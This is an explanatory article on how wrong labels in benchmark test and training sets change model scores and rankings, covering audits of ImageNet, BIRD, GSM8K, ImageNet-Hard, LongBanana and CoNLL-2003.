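The same noise rate can leave a ranking unchanged or badly distort it. Suppose the wrong labels in a test with ten classes are scattered at random. A model then matches a wrong label only if it makes a mistake and happens to choose the same class. The chance of matching a wrong label, b, would be about 3% ÷ 9, or 0.3%, for Model A and about 0.4% for Model B. They would score 91.2% and 90.3%. Both lose almost six points, but A stays ahead by nearly the same margin.

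With two classes, a model that misclassifies a wrongly labelled item always matches the wrong label. If the label errors are scattered at random, a model matches wrong labels at the same rate as it misclassifies items overall. The expected gap between two models' scores is then their true gap multiplied by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the share of labels that are wrong. At 6% noise, a one-point gap becomes 0.88 points. The models' expected order changes only if more than half the labels are wrong.

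A model can reproduce systematic errors because they follow a pattern. It may have trained on labels from the same annotators, or it may make the same mistake for another reason. If annotators consistently label national teams as locations, a model that does the same will match nearly all of those labels, while a model that follows CleanCoNLL's rule and labels them as organisations will match none. The two models' values of b can then differ by far more than the 25 points in the example.

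Adding data also reduces only the effect of scattered errors. In a small test, a few of these will favour one model by chance, but the effect averages out as the test grows. A test ten times as large with the same systematic errors would still rank Model B above Model A, and its narrower confidence intervals would make the wrong order look more certain.

### Ten test sets in 2021

Research on how test errors affect rankings largely starts with Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used confident learning to flag suspicious labels in ten common datasets of images, text and sound, then showed each flagged item to five crowd workers. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five confirmed it. By this rule, on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits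 to 10% in a collection of quick sketches, with 5.8% in ImageNet. The later relabellings of every ImageNet image found about two to three times as many errors, which would be expected because the first audit checked only flagged labels.

Northcutt and colleagues compared image classifiers on the original and the corrected labels of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the models ranked in the same order on both. Truong and colleagues cite the study as evidence that even small shares of wrong labels can substantially distort rankings, although the wrong labels in the test sets as published did not change the order.

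What they did find was a difference between large and small models. On the wrongly labelled images, larger models matched the original labels more often and the corrected labels less often. To put this into the formula, let c be the share of wrongly labelled items on which the model gives the correct answer:

corrected accuracy = (1 − ε)a + εc

change in score = ε(c − b)

Larger models had a higher a, a higher b and a lower c. With enough wrongly labelled images in the test, a smaller model would therefore score higher on the corrected labels, while the larger one still scored higher on the original labels. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that on ImageNet, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of wrongly labelled images rose by 6%. They put the starting share at 2.9%, counting only images for which the workers agreed on a different label, so ResNet-18 would overtake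 at a share of about 9% if the 6% means percentage points. On CIFAR-10, an increase of 5% was enough to reverse the ranking of another pair of models.

These results cover only the errors that confident learning found, and for ImageNet it used predictions from a single ResNet-50. The same models might rank differently on errors found by a different detector.

### Sixteen agents on BIRD

In January 2026, Jin, Choi and colleagues published an audit, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, that found the reordering Northcutt and colleagues had warned about. They examined two benchmarks in which AI systems translate questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. An AI agent tested each reference query against its database and reported any faults. Experts checked every reported fault, then looked for the same mistake elsewhere in the same database.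 They found faults in 263 of the 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from BIRD's development set, and in 76 of 121 examples (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow.

In one BIRD example, the question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counts children in kindergarten. A query in the other benchmark swaps latitude and longitude. Jin and colleagues also count a question as faulty if it has several reasonable readings or doesn't specify the form of the answer. Such ambiguity affects 30% of the faulty Mini-Dev examples, some of which also have other faults.

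To measure the effect on rankings, they drew 100 random tasks from BIRD's full development set and corrected 48 of them, a higher share than the 34% that Zhou and colleagues found in their own random sample of 200. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, so the two teams probably used different standards to distinguish ambiguity from error.

Jin and colleagues then ran 16 publicly available agents on both versions of the 100 tasks. Twelve scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. MAC-SQL climbed from 14th to fifth. The previous leader fell to seventh and the runner-up to 11th. GSR fell from fourth to 13th even though its score improved slightly, because most of the others improved more. On average, an agent moved five places.

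The published lists of tasks show how a few wrong labels can do this. Before the corrections, CHESS led an agent called SFT CodeS-15B 62% to 56%. Afterwards it led 81% to 52%, so the gap grew by 23 points. Nine tasks account for 18 of those points. On each, the corrections changed CHESS's mark from wrong to right and CodeS's from right to wrong, which widened the gap by two points. In two of the nine, the annotators had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting, and CodeS had made the same mistake.

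In the formula, c − b was about +40 points for CHESS and −8 for CodeS. CodeS may have learned some of the annotators' habits during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate labelled examples.

Wrong reference queries explain only part of the reordering. Jin and colleagues also rewrote 19 questions and corrected the background information for 17 tasks, so the agents were often answering a clearer question. In six of the nine tasks that separate CHESS from CodeS, the corrections changed the question or its background information as well as the query. Correcting only the queries produced an order that had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the order after all corrections, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

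The agents' rankings before and after full correction had a correlation of only 0.32. With 16 agents, this is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.7. The corrected ranking is also uncertain, because a score on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about nine points. But the 100 tasks were a fairly typical selection, since with their original labels they ranked the agents much as the full development set does (a correlation of 0.85).

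### A threshold of 5.09 points

Nobody has corrected all of BIRD's 1,534 development tasks and rerun the leading systems on them. Zhou and colleagues instead calculated how far corrections might move the gap between two systems. Correcting one task can change each system's score by one task, so it can change the gap by at most two. They assumed 564 faulty tasks, each of which moves the gap by the full two tasks, in a random direction and independently of the others. The standard deviation of the total change is then

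2 × √564 ÷ 1,534 = 3.1 percentage points

For 95% confidence that the leader is really ahead, the gap must be at least 1.645 times as large, or 5.09 points. BIRD's top systems are only one to three points apart, and the leader is ahead of each of the next 20 systems by less than 5.09 points.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about size is very cautious. Many corrections affect both systems alike or affect neither. If only a quarter of the faulty tasks changed the gap between the systems, each by one task, the threshold would fall to 1.3 points.

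The assumption about direction is optimistic, because it requires the faults to be scattered, meaning that they favour neither system on average. The faults clearly favoured one system in the comparison of CHESS and CodeS. If the same pattern held throughout BIRD, correcting the whole development set would also move their gap by about 23 points, more than seven of Zhou and colleagues' standard deviations. In the worst case, with every fault favouring the same system, the gap could move by 2 × 37%, or 74 points. The 5.09-point threshold is therefore too strict for two systems that behave similarly and may be too lenient for two that differ in how often they repeat the annotators' mistakes.

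Zhou and colleagues also looked for signs of systematic errors in the leaderboard by comparing how systems rank on BIRD's public development set and its hidden test set. If the development ranking were as uncertain as their calculation implies, and the test set were clean, the two rankings should have a Kendall's τ (1 minus twice the share of pairs whose order differs) of about 0.41. The actual value was 0.66, so systems that do well on one set tend to do well on the other even when their scores are close. Shared annotation errors could cause this by rewarding the same systems on both sets. However, the expected value of 0.41 assumes the deliberately cautious standard deviation, and a more realistic one would bring it closer to 0.66 even if the test set had no errors.

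### DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K

The GSM8K school maths problems have a much lower noise rate than BIRD, but correcting them also moved one model far up the ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score to the second-highest after the benchmark was revised. The Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work gives the error rate as 5%, but the 88 invalid questions it counts are 8.8% of the 997 analysed.

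GSM8K is easy for current models, so faulty answer keys can easily change their ranking. If every model answers between 97% and 99% of the sound questions correctly, those questions can separate any two models by less than two points. The 88 invalid questions can separate them by 2.6 points if one model's rate of matching the faulty keys is 30 percentage points higher than the other's. A model that answers everything correctly and matches none of the faulty keys scores 91.2% and may rank near the bottom.

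Faults in the grading program, as well as wrong keys, may have contributed to the jump. The Stanford team examined the first 100 questions and found about 30 invalid, 28 of them because of the grading program. A model that habitually writes its answers in a form the program rejects loses points throughout the benchmark. This is a systematic error too, but an audit of the answer key wouldn't find it.

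### Corrections that left the order almost unchanged

ImageNet-Hard has far more wrong labels than GSM8K, but correcting them barely changed the ranking of classifiers. Guo rescored 103 classifiers on the part of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, accepting only classes that the relabellers had found in the image. The old and new rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.93, so about 3.5% of all pairs of classifiers swapped order. Classifiers in the top ten moved by at most two places.

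The best model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, but this was the net result of two larger changes. The model gained credit for 26% of the answers previously counted as errors. It lost credit for 13% of those previously counted as correct, or 8.4% of the images, because the class it had named wasn't in the picture. Guo's counts imply that about 23% of the images in this comparison had a wrong label, so the best model had matched roughly 37% of the wrong labels. A value of 30% for Model B in the example above is therefore realistic.

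The scoring rule affects the score more here than the corrections do. When Guo accepted the newly found classes as well as the original label, the best model gained eight points instead of one. This lenient scoring no longer penalizes right answers that the original label missed, but it still gives credit for wrong answers that match an incorrect original label.

The ranking also changed little in an audit of image generators. *LONGBANANA* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on 90 tasks that each require combining about 32 reference pictures into one new image. To produce the reference labels, an annotator judged whether the finished image met each requirement, such as the number of handbags in the scene, fully, partly or not at all, for a total of 4,670 judgments per system. Later reviews changed 5.7% of these labels. One system's score moved by 3.1 points, but the top system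 stayed the same and τ was 0.95, equivalent to about one pair of systems trading places.

The scores moved by 1.5 points on average. If the corrections had gone up and down at random, a typical shift would have been about 0.35 points at most, so most of them must have gone in one direction. Annotators who are too generous or too strict with everyone shift all the scores together without changing their order. FrontierMath's scores also all rose after its correction.

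Some wrong labels probably remain in LongBanana. Cao and colleagues checked a random sample of 5,604 labels late in the process and corrected 3.34% of them. At that rate, about 1,560 of all 46,700 labels would have been wrong, but the changes made after this audit, both inside and outside the sample, account for only about 610. If the sample was representative, about 950 labels (2%) are still wrong.

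| Benchmark | Wrong or corrected labels | Systems | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, 100 tasks | 48% | 16 | Moves of up to nine places |
| GSM8K | 8.8% | Not comparable | One model from third-lowest to second |
| ImageNet-Hard, images from ImageNet | about 23% | 103 | τ = 0.93, top ten move by up to two places |
| LongBanana | 5.7% | 10 | τ = 0.95, same leader |

The noise rate doesn't separate the first two cases from the last two, since GSM8K has fewer errors than ImageNet-Hard but a much larger jump. Judging by the formula, the relevant quantities are how much c − b differs between systems and how far apart their scores are.

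On BIRD, c − b differed by almost 50 points between two agents. Each LongBanana label belongs to a single new image from a single system, so a generator can't learn to repeat an annotator's mistake about it. The classifiers on ImageNet-Hard could learn ImageNet's mistakes, but most of them trained on ImageNet's labels and probably learned many of the same ones. They also range from networks trained only on ImageNet to models pretrained on billions of images, so many of their scores are probably too far apart for wrong labels to reverse their order.

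The gaps between models are usually smallest near the top of a ranking, so a τ of 0.93 across 103 models is little help in choosing between the first and the third.

### Wrong labels in training data

A wrong label in a test set directly lowers the score of any model that answers correctly. A wrong label in training data has an indirect effect, because a model learns from thousands of labels and can sometimes ignore the wrong ones. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured how well models do this by training the same kind of model on several versions of the labels for 5,885 CoNLL-2003 training sentences. They gave every model the same test, with CleanCoNLL's labels as the reference.

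The expert version contains the original CoNLL-2003 labels. The crowd version uses the majority vote of crowd workers. A better crowd version uses the correct label wherever at least one worker gave it, which is the best that any method of combining the workers' votes could achieve. The other three versions come from lists of known names, from a mixture of simple rules and older models, and from GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. Each version's noise share is 100 minus the F1 of its labels against the clean version.

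For each version, Merdjanovska and colleagues also created simulated noise. They counted how often the real annotators had confused each pair of classes and changed clean labels at the same rates. They chose the words to change at random, so the simulated noise doesn't reproduce the patterns in which words the annotators mislabeled.

| Source of labels | Real noise | F1 after training | Simulated noise | F1 after training |
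|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 94.0 | – | – |
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 5.9% | 93.7 |
| Crowd, best combination | 15.3% | 86.7 | 17.9% | 88.9 |
| Crowd, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 41.3% | 72.4 |
| Lists of names | 31.3% | 70.8 | 39.2% | 74.5 |
| Rules and older models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 41.2% | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 47.2% | 68.6 |

Real noise did more damage than simulated noise in five of the six versions, even though the simulated versions contained somewhat more noise. The difference averaged 2.5 points across all six. The exception was the mixture of rules and older models, where simulated noise was worse by 2.8 points.

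The difference between simulated and real noise is largest for the experts' labels. Simulated noise of 5.9% lowered the model's score by only 0.3 points, while real noise of 5.5% lowered it by 4.2. At the lower noise levels, models trained on simulated noise usually labeled names correctly in the test even when those names had been mislabeled in training, whereas models trained on real noise repeated the wrong labels.

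Part of those 4.2 points, however, comes from a changed labeling rule for national teams. A model trained on the original labels learned the old rule but was tested on labels that follow CleanCoNLL's new one, so it would lose points even if the original annotators had made no errors.

On five of the six versions of the training labels, the model scored higher in the test than its training labels do against the clean ones. For example, the majority-vote labels have an F1 of 63.4 and produced a model with 70.5. The training and test sentences differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training averaged out some of the errors. The exception was the experts' labels, which have an F1 of 94.5 and produced a model with 89.8. Their errors are the most consistent, so training could average out few of them.

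Merdjanovska and colleagues also trained models for 100 passes through the data instead of ten, to see how they pick up noise. With simulated noise, the models agreed better with the clean labels than with the noisy ones during the early passes, and memorised the wrong labels only later. With real noise, they fitted the wrong labels from the beginning. Some methods for coping with noisy data rely on stopping training before memorisation starts. Even when the researchers used the clean test set to pick the best moment to stop, the average score rose only from 77.2 to 77.8.

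Removing the sentences with wrong labels worked much better. Training only on clean sentences, with perfect knowledge of which ones were clean, raised the average to 86.0, and the result for the majority-vote labels from 70.5 to 86.0. The best of six existing methods for automatically finding wrongly labeled sentences or correcting their labels reached an average of only 78.4. With the experts' labels, even perfect removal added half a point. If a rule about national teams accounts for many of the differences, removing those sentences also removes the examples that could have taught a model the new rule.

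All these losses were visible because the test set was clean. If the test labels had contained the same systematic errors as the training labels, a model that learned those errors would have gained points for repeating them. Annotators often label the training and test sets together, under the same guidelines, so an ordinary test score is least likely to reveal the errors that do the most harm in training.
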